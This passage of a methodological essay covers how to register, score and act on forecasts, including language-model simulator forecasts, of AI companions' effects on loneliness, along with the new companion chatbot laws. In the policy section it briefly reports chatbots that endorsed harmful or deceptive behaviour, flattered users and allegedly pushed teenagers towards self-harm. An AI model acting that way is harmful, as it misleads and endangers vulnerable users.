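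Bounds are even less informative about a gap, because people are missing from both groups. *Severe neonatal complications and long-term health-related quality of life*, a study of people born very early or very small, used a milder version, filling in missing scores at the 90th percentile for one group and the 10th for the other, then swapping the two. Suppose 80 per cent of each group in the companion cohort respond, with average loneliness scores of 46 and 42 and an SD of 20. The same method gives a gap anywhere between −7 and 13 points, a range that includes both zero and a forecast of 10.

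Researchers can use pattern-mixture models to test how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. This is more useful than assuming that every missing companion user is extremely lonely and every missing non-user is content, which few people would expect. The models assume that missing people differ from similar respondents by a set amount, which the researchers then vary. *Researching COVID to enhance recovery (RECOVER) pediatric study protocol* commits its researchers to such checks in advance, alongside imputation and weighting.

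For the running example, suppose the estimated gap is 4 points and only the missing daily users differ from what their records suggest.

| Retention among daily users | Error in the gap if the missing users differ by 10 points | Difference needed to erase a 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 37.1% | 6.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 60% | 4 points | 10 points |
| 80% | 2 points | 20 points |

A hidden difference of 6 points is plausible, but one of 20 points, a full SD, would be surprising. The result at 80 per cent retention is therefore fairly secure, even though the strict bounds are wide.

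### What to register

A preregistration should include a separate forecast of dropout. In *Retention strategies in longitudinal cohort studies*, Teague, Youssef and colleagues (2018) found that 143 cohorts kept an average of 73.5 per cent of their participants over an average of 4.3 years. That average retention rate is a reasonable baseline, but retention varied between cohorts with an SD of 20 percentage points, so a forecast for daily users should start with a wide interval.

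Simulators are badly suited to predicting dropout because a digital twin answers every questionnaire it receives. The forecaster needs a separate model of who leaves, fitted to the cohort's first few waves. *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context* cites evidence that people's past survey experiences predict whether they respond to later surveys, so missed waves and time on a panel are obvious predictors. A dropout forecast can also be scored within months, long before the loneliness forecast.

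The forecaster should then register one prediction for the gap among people who respond and another for the gap in the full cohort. The team can observe the responders' gap directly, but differences in who responds may distort it. The full-cohort gap is closer to what people want to know, but it depends on how the team adjusts for nonresponse. To predict the responders' gap, the forecaster can weight each twin by its human's estimated chance of responding at month 36. If the simulator predicts the responders' gap correctly but not the full-cohort gap, the error may lie in the team's adjustment.

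The running example's minimum of 400 respondents per group limits sampling error, but a minimum retention rate is also needed to limit bias from dropout. If the cohort enrols 2,160 daily users, it could meet the 400-person minimum with only 19 per cent retention. The suggested minimum in the table above is 60 per cent because, below that level, a 10-point difference between missing and retained users would produce an error larger than the 4 points chosen as the smallest difference that matters. The 10-point figure is a judgement, and a more cautious team could set the minimum at 80 per cent.

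| Part of the dropout plan | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Dropout forecast | Share of each group, among people still alive, that answers at 36 months; 70% of daily users (80 per cent interval 45–90%) and 75% of the comparison group (50–93%) |
| Main forecast | Adjusted gap in the full cohort |
| Second forecast | Adjusted gap among respondents, with no correction for dropout |
| Primary adjustment | Multiple imputation, done separately in each group, using loneliness at every earlier wave, enrolment answers and device logs; no language models |
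| Sensitivity checks | Missing daily users 5 and 10 points more or less lonely than imputed; worst-case bounds |
| Unresolved | The main forecast if fewer than 60% of either group respond; both gap forecasts if fewer than 400 people in either group respond |
| Who decides | The cohort's data office, from the number of respondents alone, before anyone analyses the answers |

An unresolved forecast counts as neither a success nor a failure. It should stay on the cohort team's public list, with the retention figure and the bounds beside it. If the study loses its funding in 2029, the three-year forecast is also unresolved. The 24-month result can't replace the missing three-year result, because the two are different quantities.

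### Keeping people in the study

The simplest improvement for a cohort like the Character.AI one would be to collect contact details, which its researchers did not do, in keeping with Prolific's rules. Teague and colleagues found that median retention was 91 per cent in studies that had participants fill in a detailed contact form at the start and 78 per cent in studies that did not. Only seven studies used the form, and the association was no longer clear after adjustment for other strategies. Still, contact details would have helped with the problem that caused nearly all of the Character.AI losses.

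The evidence on payments is mixed. *A systematic review of the effect of retention methods* (Booker, Harding and Benzeval, 2011) covered 28 studies, including 11 randomised trials, and found that incentives raised retention, with larger incentives working better. Teague and colleagues found similar retention in cohorts that offered cash or vouchers (78 per cent) and those that didn't (80 per cent). Their comparison is weaker evidence because cohorts that expect trouble keeping people may be more likely to pay them. Their comparison of phone reminders has the same problem. Cohorts that used reminders had lower retention (73 against 81 per cent), probably because researchers call when people stop responding.

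Experiments on recruitment websites have also produced mixed results on whether pay affects attrition. Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, found that pay significantly predicted attrition among 359 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, an experiment with 1,798 people on Prolific, found no significant effect of paying £9 an hour instead of £6, or of adding a completion bonus. Fair pay is still worth offering, but a higher rate cannot retain participants who never see the invitation.

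The Prolific experiment also found that 80 per cent of people completed all five sessions when these were a week apart, but only 50 per cent when they were four weeks apart. This is not a good reason to add waves to a three-year cohort, because the weekly group finished after four weeks and the other group after 16. If the weekly group had kept losing a fifth of its members every four weeks, only 41 per cent would have been left after 16 weeks.

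Making participation easier has better support. Teague and colleagues found that cohorts offering another way to answer, such as by phone instead of in person, kept 86 per cent of participants, while the others kept 76 per cent. This association remained after adjustment for other strategies.

Researchers should also let people return after missing a wave. Prolific's *How to run longitudinal studies* explains that someone who misses one wave may be ineligible for the next, a setting that can permanently exclude people who were only busy for a week. In Folk and Dunn's study, according to Hedrih, 466 people completed three of the four surveys, and a strict rule would have excluded many of them. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a 23-wave survey of Austrian voters, kept inviting people and retained many even after long breaks between waves.

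Linked records, such as prescriptions, can show whether the people who leave a study differ from those who stay. If daily users who leave start taking antidepressants twice as often as similar users who stay, the missing answers are probably not missing at random, and the team should take the more pessimistic sensitivity checks seriously. Researchers need permission at enrolment to keep using these records after a participant drops out. Linked records do little to keep people in a study. Retention was 81 per cent in cohorts that drew some data from records or relatives and 79 per cent in those that did not.

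The team can also offer a larger payment and a five-minute phone call to a random sample of the people who don't respond in 2030. If 20 per cent of the cohort is missing and 60 per cent of the sampled non-respondents answer, the share still unaccounted for falls from 20 to 8 per cent. The worst-case range for the share of people who are often lonely narrows from 20 percentage points to 8, plus some sampling error. The team also learns directly whether the non-respondents were lonelier than expected from their records.

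## Scoring the forecasts

When the cohort team publishes the adjusted gap, the data office can score every forecast on its list. The score has to account for the whole predicted distribution, because a forecaster who predicts 4 points with an interval from 3 to 5 makes a much more precise claim than one who predicts 4 points with an interval from −1 to 9.

### Three scoring rules

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better in all the versions below.

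The Brier score applies to yes-or-no questions:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 per cent chance that the loneliness gap will reach 4 points. Her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she exaggerates and reports 1. Without the square, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so she would do better by exaggerating and the rule would no longer be proper.

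The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the observed result)

For a continuous quantity, the logarithmic score uses the probability density instead of the probability. This score suits rare outcomes. Suppose 1 per cent of users come to severe harm, and one forecaster says 1 per cent while another says 0.1 per cent. The second forecaster's average Brier score is less than 1 per cent worse than the first's, but her average logarithmic score is 25 per cent worse. The drawback is that anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

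The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) suits a quantity such as the gap in points:

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)]² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than *x*, while *H*(*x*) is 0 below the observed result and 1 from there upwards. The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast that is a single number it equals the ordinary absolute error. For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and spread *σ*, the integral becomes

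CRPS = *σ* × {*z* × [2Φ(*z*) − 1] + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π}

where *z* is (observed − *μ*)/*σ*, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density.

| Target quantity | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Gap in loneliness, well-being or minutes with people | CRPS |
| Share of participants who answer the last wave | CRPS |
| Whether the gap reaches the smallest difference that matters | Brier |
| Number of people with a rare, severe rise in loneliness | Logarithmic |

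### Right direction, wrong size

Suppose a simulator predicts that companion use will raise loneliness by 0.20 SD, with a forecast spread of 0.05. A baseline forecast predicts no increase, with a spread of 0.10. The cohort study then finds an increase of 0.05 SD, or 1 point on the 100-point scale.

| | Simulator | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the result, in SD | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| *z* | −3 | 0.5 |
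| CRPS | 0.122 | 0.033 |
| Logarithmic score | 2.42 | −1.26 |
| Forecast probability of any increase | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| Brier score for "loneliness will increase" | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The simulator's CRPS is clearly worse than the baseline's, although the simulator got the direction right and the baseline predicted no change. Overconfidence explains part of the gap. With a spread of 0.19 SD, the same as in the sample registration, the simulator's CRPS would have been 0.089, still worse than the baseline's because the central estimate was too high. With the original spreads, the simulator would have beaten the baseline only if the observed increase had been above about 0.11 SD. A logarithmic score can be negative because a density can exceed 1, so only the difference between the two scores matters.

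A Brier score on direction alone would reverse the conclusion. Direction is a weak test because a random guess is right half the time, and anyone who has read the headlines about chatbots and loneliness will do better than that. Self-selection alone could also make the gap positive.

OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour show the same problem in real data. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time, but their forecasts as a whole were no better than assuming no change.

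### The rivals a simulator should face

The simplest baseline predicts no gap. It still needs a spread, which can reasonably be set to its typical error in past studies. In Vivalt's tests, the typical error of always predicting zero was about 0.20 SD, or 4 points, close to the 3.8 points in the sample registration. If the simulator and a baseline have the same spread, the one closer to the published gap scores better. The registered forecast of 4 points would therefore beat the "no gap" baseline if the published gap were above 2 points, and the 2-point baseline if it were above 3.

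A baseline that carries the last wave's result forward is harder to beat. If the gap is 2 points at 12 months, this baseline predicts 2 points at 36 months. Only forecasters who have seen the 12-month result can use it, so it should be compared with the later updates, not the original entry.

A regression on enrolment data predicts later loneliness from facts such as age, relationship status and earlier loneliness. Nobody will have three-year outcomes for this cohort when the forecasts are due, so the forecaster has to fit the regression to an older panel. The regression could be very competitive at predicting the average loneliness of daily users. But if it is linear and uses only the variables that the cohort team adjusts for, its predicted adjusted gap is exactly zero, the same as the "no gap" baseline. It differs from that baseline only if it includes other variables, such as shyness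 or the number of close friends.

Gao and colleagues' comparison on American survey data would also suit the digital twins' predictions about individuals. In 2030, the cohort team could fit regressions to random blocks of 50, 100 or 200 participants and test them on everyone else. If a regression fitted to 50 people predicted as accurately as the twins, the twins would have been no more useful for prediction than real answers from 50 participants.

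The remaining comparison is with human experts, whose forecasting record is mixed. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the real effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field made no difference. People who were more confident in their accuracy tended to be less accurate. The paper also identified a group of unusually good forecasters, and its revised abstract recommends shrinking forecasts towards smaller effects and giving more weight to people with a good record.

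*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists often predicted behaviour less accurately than simple heuristics did, and overestimated how well behavioural interventions work.

Those forecasts mostly concerned experiments. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, set a task closer to a cohort forecast. Teams of social scientists received several years of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction and political polarisation, and predicted each month of the following year. Their forecasts were compared with three benchmarks: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value) and a linear trend. In the first tournament, with 86 teams, the scientists' forecasts were significantly more accurate than all three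 benchmarks on only one measure. In the second, which began six months later with newer data, they were on five.

Life satisfaction, the measure most like loneliness, was the only one with substantial evidence that the scientists had beaten a sample of the general public. However, they did not significantly beat all three simple models on it in either tournament. The Forecasting Collaborative found that scientists with expertise in the subject were more accurate, whereas DellaVigna and Vivalt did not. Expertise may help more in forecasting a national trend than in forecasting the effect of an unfamiliar intervention.

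A cohort team could recruit human forecasters to compare with the simulator through the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post studies for others to forecast. Surveys there typically receive about 50 responses, and one project has asked for predictions about an AI-driven mental health app in Mexico. The experts should receive the same protocol as the simulator and give a full distribution. If the forecaster halves the simulator's output, the simulator may beat the raw expert average only because of that correction, so the team should register both a raw expert forecast and one shrunk in the same way.

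### Sampling error and the noise ceiling

Vivalt allows for sampling error in the published results by subtracting the sampling variance from each squared error:

adjusted squared error = (forecast − published effect)² − (standard error)²

She then averages the results. For GPT-6 Astra, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015 on the studies with known standard errors, so more than a third of the apparent error was noise in the human results. The correction works only on average. A forecast that exactly matches the published effect gets a negative adjusted error, which is meaningless for a single result.

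The forecast in the running example needs no such correction, because it predicts the published estimate and its spread already includes 0.7 points of sampling error. Subtracting sampling error from the score as well would count it twice.

The noise ceiling is the best expected score any forecast could achieve given the noise. To estimate it, the cohort team can randomly split each group in half, calculate the adjusted gap in each half of the cohort and record the difference between the two gaps, then repeat this 1,000 times. Half the standard deviation (SD) of those differences approximates the standard error of the full estimate. For the planned cohort, the SD should be about 1.4 points, which gives a standard error of about 0.7.

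Someone who knew the true gap exactly would still predict the measured gap with a spread of 0.7 points, and their CRPS would average 0.7/√π, or about 0.4 points. A calibrated forecast with a spread of 3.8 points would average about 2.1 points. Nearly all of the difference comes from uncertainty about the effect, so a larger sample would do little to improve the score.

If a team ranks many outcomes instead, it can correlate the two halves' rankings, as Bafna and colleagues did in Baltimore. The correlation between halves is a cautious ceiling, because each half is noisier than the full sample. When two halves correlate at *r*, a perfect forecast should correlate with the full sample at about

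√[2*r*/(1 + *r*)]

For the employment differences in Baltimore, *r* was 0.55, so the formula gives a ceiling of 0.84. The simulation could therefore score 0.57, slightly above the supposed ceiling of 0.55, and still have room to improve.

### Fifty outcomes are not fifty tests

A cohort questionnaire could easily supply fifty outcomes, and a simulator that beat the baseline on 40 of them would look very impressive. But outcomes from one cohort tend to move together, so the effective number of independent tests is

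*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

where *n* is the number of outcomes and *ρ* is the average correlation between the forecast errors.

| Correlation between errors | What 50 outcomes are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 independent tests |
| 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |

Scoring more outcomes from the same cohort adds little evidence. If their forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand outcomes would count as only about two independent tests. Ten outcomes from each of five cohorts would count as about nine, provided that errors in different cohorts are unrelated. The team can't estimate the correlation from a single cohort, because each outcome produces only one forecast error, so it should report its conclusions for several plausible values.

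Vivalt had a similar problem, with 862 forecasts from only 21 papers. In her main method, she averaged the errors within each paper and then gave every paper equal weight. Applied here, that method would count a cohort with fifty outcomes as one study. It put Astra's mean squared error 47 per cent below that of always predicting zero. When she weighted every question equally, the error was 36 per cent lower. Because the weighting affects the score, the registration has to specify it.

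### Scoring the early waves

The twins in the sample registration also answered the questionnaire for months 3 and 12, so the team can score those forecasts years before the main 36-month forecast. Each forecast needs its own baseline and entry on the public list, where the 36-month forecast stays marked as unscored. The team should not average scores across waves, because two easy early forecasts could hide a large error at month 36.

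Early waves provide little evidence about slow effects. Suppose one forecaster expects the gap to grow steadily to 4 points by month 36 and another expects no gap at any time. At month 3 their predictions differ by 0.3 points, about half of the cohort's sampling error. At month 12 they differ by 1.3 points, roughly twice the sampling error, so the result may begin to favour one of them. But a 1.3-point gap at month 12 would fit an effect that levels off just as well as one that keeps growing.

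A surrogate outcome is an early result that stands in for a later one. A good score at month 3 would be a poor surrogate for a good score at month 36, but a very bad early score is more useful. If a simulator predicts a gap of 6 points at month 3 and the gap in the cohort is 0.5, something is wrong with its account of the first few months. Its 36-month forecast is still scored at month 36, because dropping forecasts that start badly would make the remaining ones look better than they are.

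The team can also register the change in the gap from month 12 to month 36 as a separate target. A forecaster who repeats the 12-month gap is predicting no change, so this score measures skill in forecasting the later years.

### What one score is worth

Suppose the published gap is exactly 4 points, as the sample registration predicted. The simulator's forecast gave that result only 1.7 times the probability density that the "no gap" baseline did, because both distributions were wide. A reader who had thought the two equally credible should now give the simulator a probability of about 64 per cent. If the simulator's forecasts were right, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take an average of five or six independent results like this one.

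Narrower forecasts are more informative. In the worked case with spreads of 0.05 and 0.10, the baseline assigned the result about 40 times the density the simulator did. This is strong evidence against the simulator's stated distribution, but not against every forecast the simulator might produce.

A single win may also be luck. Only one of the top teams in the Forecasting Collaborative's first tournament was among the winners of the second.

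A good score is the strongest evidence about the same simulator, with the same prompts and correction, forecasting the same outcome in a similar cohort. It is weaker evidence about a newer model. On the same 21 papers, the five most recent models that Vivalt tested had mean squared errors between 0.021 and 0.024, compared with 0.030 for the oldest, so a new version may well perform much like its predecessor. But those were mostly experiments, and the newer model could still behave differently over three simulated years. Testing it on the old cohort would not show whether it does, because its training data may include the results. Bafna and colleagues point out that every new survey wave supplies questions that are in no model's training data, and these offer a fairer test.

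Applying the score to another product requires more caution. The running example covers whichever companions people used between 2027 and 2030, so its score mostly reflects the popular ones. It would be weak evidence of how well the simulator forecasts the effects of a new companion that phones users every evening, because almost nobody in the cohort would have used one like it. Longer horizons raise a similar problem. A simulator could correctly forecast the effect at three years because it levelled off after the first, yet be wrong about ten years if people's friendships eventually lapse.

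A bad score means this simulator should not guide decisions about this outcome without a major change, but a different method using the same language model might do better. If the twins failed and the direct forecast from the same model succeeded, the problem is probably the simulation rather than a lack of relevant information in the model.

### A bad simulator or a failed study

The team has to register its tests of the cohort study before anyone sees a score, because losing forecasters will be tempted to blame the study. One test checks whether the loneliness scale detects differences that should certainly exist. If people who lost a partner during the study are no lonelier than everyone else, the scale has probably failed. Another test checks whether the groups really differed in companion use. If most daily users quit in the first month and half of the comparison group started, the published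 gap between the groups is still the registered target, but it provides very little evidence about the effects of years of companionship.

The other forecasts help as well.

| Registered checks | Simulator | Baselines and experts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Misses | Accurate | The simulator is at fault |
| Passed | Misses | Miss in the same direction | The result was surprising, or the study has a flaw that the checks missed |
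| Failed | Any score | Any score | The study can't settle the question |

A second cohort would help separate the two explanations in the middle row. The failed checks in the last row also apply to winning simulators, because correctly predicting the results of a flawed study doesn't show that a simulator models companion users accurately.

When the simulator causes the error in a forecast, the next step is to find out which part failed. Williams and colleagues did this by rerunning their simulation with conversations from the new model's actual release. Any remaining error came from the simulated environment, and the change between the two runs showed how much came from using old conversations. Without the environment's errors, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They also found that the two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled out, so a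 forecast can score well overall even when both are present.

A cohort team could do the same with an archived open-weight model. In 2030 the team would rerun the simulation, giving the twins the participants' real histories of companion use, breakups and bereavements, but not their loneliness scores. If the predicted gap moved close to the published one, the original error came mainly from wrong predictions of what would happen to people. If the predicted gap stayed at 4 points when the real gap was 1, the error came from wrong predictions of how those events and the companion affect loneliness. The second run can't improve the registered score, because by then the team knows the published result.

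## Acting on forecasts before they are scored

Nobody can score the three-year forecast before 2030, but many people have to make decisions about AI companions sooner. A company has to choose whether its companion remembers past conversations, sends the first message and lets a session run all night. Legislators have to set age limits. A therapist whose patient talks to a companion every evening has to give advice at the next appointment. Leaving everything as it is until 2030 is also a decision, and it may not be the safest option.

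### The rules so far and the evidence behind them

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Mondaq, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect*, 2026). In September 2026 the state added stricter rules for children in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law (National Law Review, *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, 2026). Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026) describes a temporary ban on toys that contain companion chatbots.

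Since November 2025, New York has required AI companion operators to have a suicide protocol and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader law, which El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026) summarises. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the start date approached.

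| Rule | Dates | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A protocol for suicide and self-harm; disclosure that the chatbot is AI; yearly reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July 2027 | For children, by default: one hour at a time, two hours a day, no push notifications and, with some exceptions from age 16, no memory of earlier chats. No simulated romance; independent audits |
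| California, SB 867 | Until 1 January 2031 | No toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 |
| New York, 2026 law | 1 January 2027 | For under-18s: no posing as a human, friend, partner or mentor; no unprompted emotional questions |
| China | In force since 15 July 2026 | Rules for AI services that imitate human interaction |

California acted before long-term evidence was available. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes the full effects of turning to AI instead of human connection as "unknown". Legislators still passed the bill 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author.

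The evidence they had was mostly about acute harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists lawsuits over suicides and violence, and a letter from 42 state attorneys general about chatbots that groomed children or encouraged them to hurt themselves. It also cites an experiment in which AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to make up after a quarrel. In New York, Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents" (Gioino, *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action*, 2026). Supporters of the law pointed to chatbots that had allegedly pushed teenagers towards suicide.

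That evidence is enough to justify a suicide protocol, whatever a cohort study later finds about average loneliness. Forecasts of slow effects matter most for choices on which that evidence gives little guidance, such as whether a daily limit should be two hours or four, or whether an adult's companion should remember last week's conversation.

A forecast about adults is weak evidence about teenagers. The running example covers only adults, and AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) notes that the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues also excluded people under 18. But the new rules will also affect some adults. New York's restrictions apply to anyone the company has not confirmed is an adult, and in California, an operator that doesn't check ages must give every user the protections meant for children.

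Acting early also has drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, writing that it might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors, who need to learn how to use AI safely. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, says several categories in New York's law are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement. A company unsure what counts as posing as a friend may make its chatbot colder than the law requires.

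### How much weight to give an unscored forecast

A decision-maker can combine a simulator forecast with what is already known:

1. Before looking at the forecast, write down what the human evidence implies about the size of the effect and how uncertain it is. This is the prior.
2. Correct the forecast for any known exaggeration.
3. Estimate the simulator's error spread from how badly the same method missed on questions with known answers, and widen it for the longer horizon.
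4. Average the prior and the forecast, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller spread.
5. Reduce the simulator's weight if its model has read the studies behind the prior.
6. Calculate the chance that the harm is large enough to justify acting.

Suppose the prior for harm, meaning the causal effect of daily companion use on loneliness after three years, is centred on zero with a spread of 0.10 SD. Suppose also that the simulator's corrected forecast of this effect is 0.20 SD, with an error spread of 0.15 SD. A decision-maker needs this separate forecast because the registered one in the running example is for an adjusted gap.

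With normal distributions, the calculation is

simulator's weight = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.31

updated estimate = 0.31 × 0.20 + 0.69 × 0 = 0.06

updated spread = √[0.10² × 0.15² / (0.10² + 0.15²)] = 0.08

The updated estimate is only about 1.2 points on the 100-point loneliness scale. The chance that harm exceeds 0.1 SD, or 2 points, rises from 16 per cent before the forecast to about 32 per cent after it. The chance that it exceeds 4 points, the smallest difference that matters for an individual user, is about 5 per cent.

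The error spread of 0.15 combines the 0.12 SD of ordinary forecasting error from Vivalt's tests with a further 0.09 for the differences between those tests and three years of companionship, since √(0.12² + 0.09²) = 0.15. This is a favourable estimate of the simulator's error, because the 0.12 comes from direct forecasts, mostly of economics trials. The correction worked through earlier used 0.125 instead of 0.09, which raises the error spread to 0.17 and the chance of harm above 0.1 SD to 28 per cent.

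Lifelike simulated users don't justify assuming a smaller error. Li and Ji repeated their comparison in two more experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, and again found no consistent relationship between realistic answers and accurate effect estimates. When they rewrote some of the persuasive messages to argue the opposite case, the simulated people's attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but their behaviour did not consistently do so. A forecast about time spent with friends may therefore need a wider error spread than one about feelings.

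The choice of prior can matter more than the forecast. The experiments on AI users suggest that companions cause slight harm, so someone could reasonably centre the prior on 0.1 SD instead of zero. The chance of harm above 0.1 SD would then be 50 per cent before the forecast and 64 per cent after it. Two regulators who agree about the simulator but start from different priors could still disagree about what to do, so it would help if both published their priors.

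Combining the simulator with the prior can also count the same evidence twice. If the simulator's model and the prior both draw on the French trial, their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the simulator falls from 0.31 to 0.14, and the chance of harm above 0.1 SD falls to about 23 per cent. With a correlation of two thirds, the best weight for the simulator is zero.

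### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a company is considering a default that ends each session after an hour unless the user turns it off. Over three years, the lost comfort and annoyance cost 1 unit. Doing nothing costs 4 units if the harm exceeds 0.1 SD and nothing otherwise. If the default would prevent the harm completely, the company should act when

chance of harm × 4 > 1

so the break-even chance is 25 per cent. All of these costs are invented, and real harm doesn't begin abruptly at 0.1 SD, but the example shows how much depends on the assumed error.

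| Simulator's error spread | Updated estimate, in SD | Chance of harm above 0.1 SD | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 91% | 3.6 | Act |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 2.0 | Act |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 32% | 1.3 | Act |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 25% | 1.0 | About even |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.8 | Wait |
| No forecast | 0.00 | 16% | 0.6 | Wait |

The forecast changes the decision only if its error spread is below about 0.20, and nobody can currently confirm that for a three-year forecast. The correlation of 0.5 would also reverse the decision, because 23 per cent is below the break-even point.

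More drastic measures need better evidence. An outright ban whose drawbacks came to 2 units would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were above 50 per cent, which would require the simulator's error spread to be below 0.10. The same threshold applies to the one-hour default if it prevents only half of the harm. Even if the forecast that companions cause loneliness is correct, time limits may not cure it, since people may spend the extra hour alone with another app.

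Whether to act on a forecast also depends on whose losses are counted. A company loses revenue when people chat less, while its users and their friends suffer most of the harm from loneliness. Weighing only its own losses, the company will therefore favour waiting even when a regulator would not, and this is a better argument for regulation than any single forecast.

### Four ways to learn sooner

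**Early waves.** The 12-month results should arrive two years before the final ones. Suppose the cohort team estimates the effect at 12 months as 0.02 SD, with a spread of 0.10 SD after allowing for the added uncertainty of applying it to 36 months. The chance of harm above 0.1 SD then falls from 32 to 19 per cent, and the company in the example should drop its one-hour limit. If the 12-month estimate is instead 0.10 SD, the chance rises only to 36 per cent. The spread is an assumption, because the early waves can't show whether a slow effect begins in the third year.

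Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines several early outcomes into a prediction of a later one. Researchers first estimate how the early outcomes relate to the later one in an older dataset that contains both, then apply that relationship to the early results of a new study. In a Californian job training experiment, researchers could have used the index and the first year and a half of data to estimate the programme's average effect on employment over nine years.

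For companions, the older dataset could be a panel that has measured loneliness and time with friends for many years. An invented index might be

effect at 3 years = 0.6 × rise in loneliness at 6 months + 0.2 × fall in time with friends at 6 months

with everything in SD. If companions raise loneliness by 0.10 and reduce time with friends by 0.15 at six months, the index predicts an effect of 0.09 at three years.

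That prediction assumes that companions affect later loneliness only through the early outcomes in the index, and that those outcomes predict loneliness in companion users as they did in the older panel. The second assumption is doubtful because people who saw little of their friends in 2015 had no chatbot to talk to instead.

A treatment can improve a plausible surrogate and still increase deaths. Irregular extra heartbeats predict death after a heart attack, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Mood after a conversation could be a similarly misleading surrogate for the long-term effects of AI companions, because the 15-minute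 and four-week experiments disagree. Time with friends is probably safer, but it also needs testing against long-term results.

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Two groups of skilled forecasters consider the same question separately, and each person predicts the other group's median answer. If the other group is trying to be accurate and the groups can't coordinate, a forecaster's best guess at its answer should be close to her best guess at the truth. On questions that resolved, forecasts made this way were about as accurate as those made under proper scoring rules.

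Reciprocal scoring could give a regulator a carefully considered human prior within weeks, but it can't detect a mistake that both groups share. That makes it a poor test for simulators. Their language models were trained on much of the same text, so one could predict another's answer very well while both were wrong about the effects of companions.

A simulator that has accurately predicted fifty four-week experiments deserves more trust than one that has predicted none, but how much more depends on how quickly its accuracy declines as it forecasts further ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, forecasts of events about five years away were little better than chance.

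Tetlock and three colleagues later examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects, where long-range forecasts had a reasonable chance of being accurate. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise had given no short-term advantage.

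Those results justify some use of short-term records, mainly to rule out simulators that do badly, although nuclear proliferation is a very different subject from loneliness. If an error spread of 0.15 at three months grew with the square root of time, it would reach 0.52 at three years, and the simulator's weight would fall from 31 per cent to about 4. Errors may well grow more slowly, particularly if the effects of companions level off, but only long-term results can show whether they do.

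### Ignoring forecasts, precaution and review dates

The best argument for ignoring unscored forecasts is that anyone can produce one. No simulator has a record of predicting the effects of AI companions over three years. If legislators began to accept such forecasts as evidence, companies could commission reassuring ones and campaigners alarming ones much faster than researchers could check them. A simulator with a weight of 4 per cent would hardly change a decision anyway. But people who ignore simulator forecasts still have to rely on some expectation, often an intuition with no stated error.

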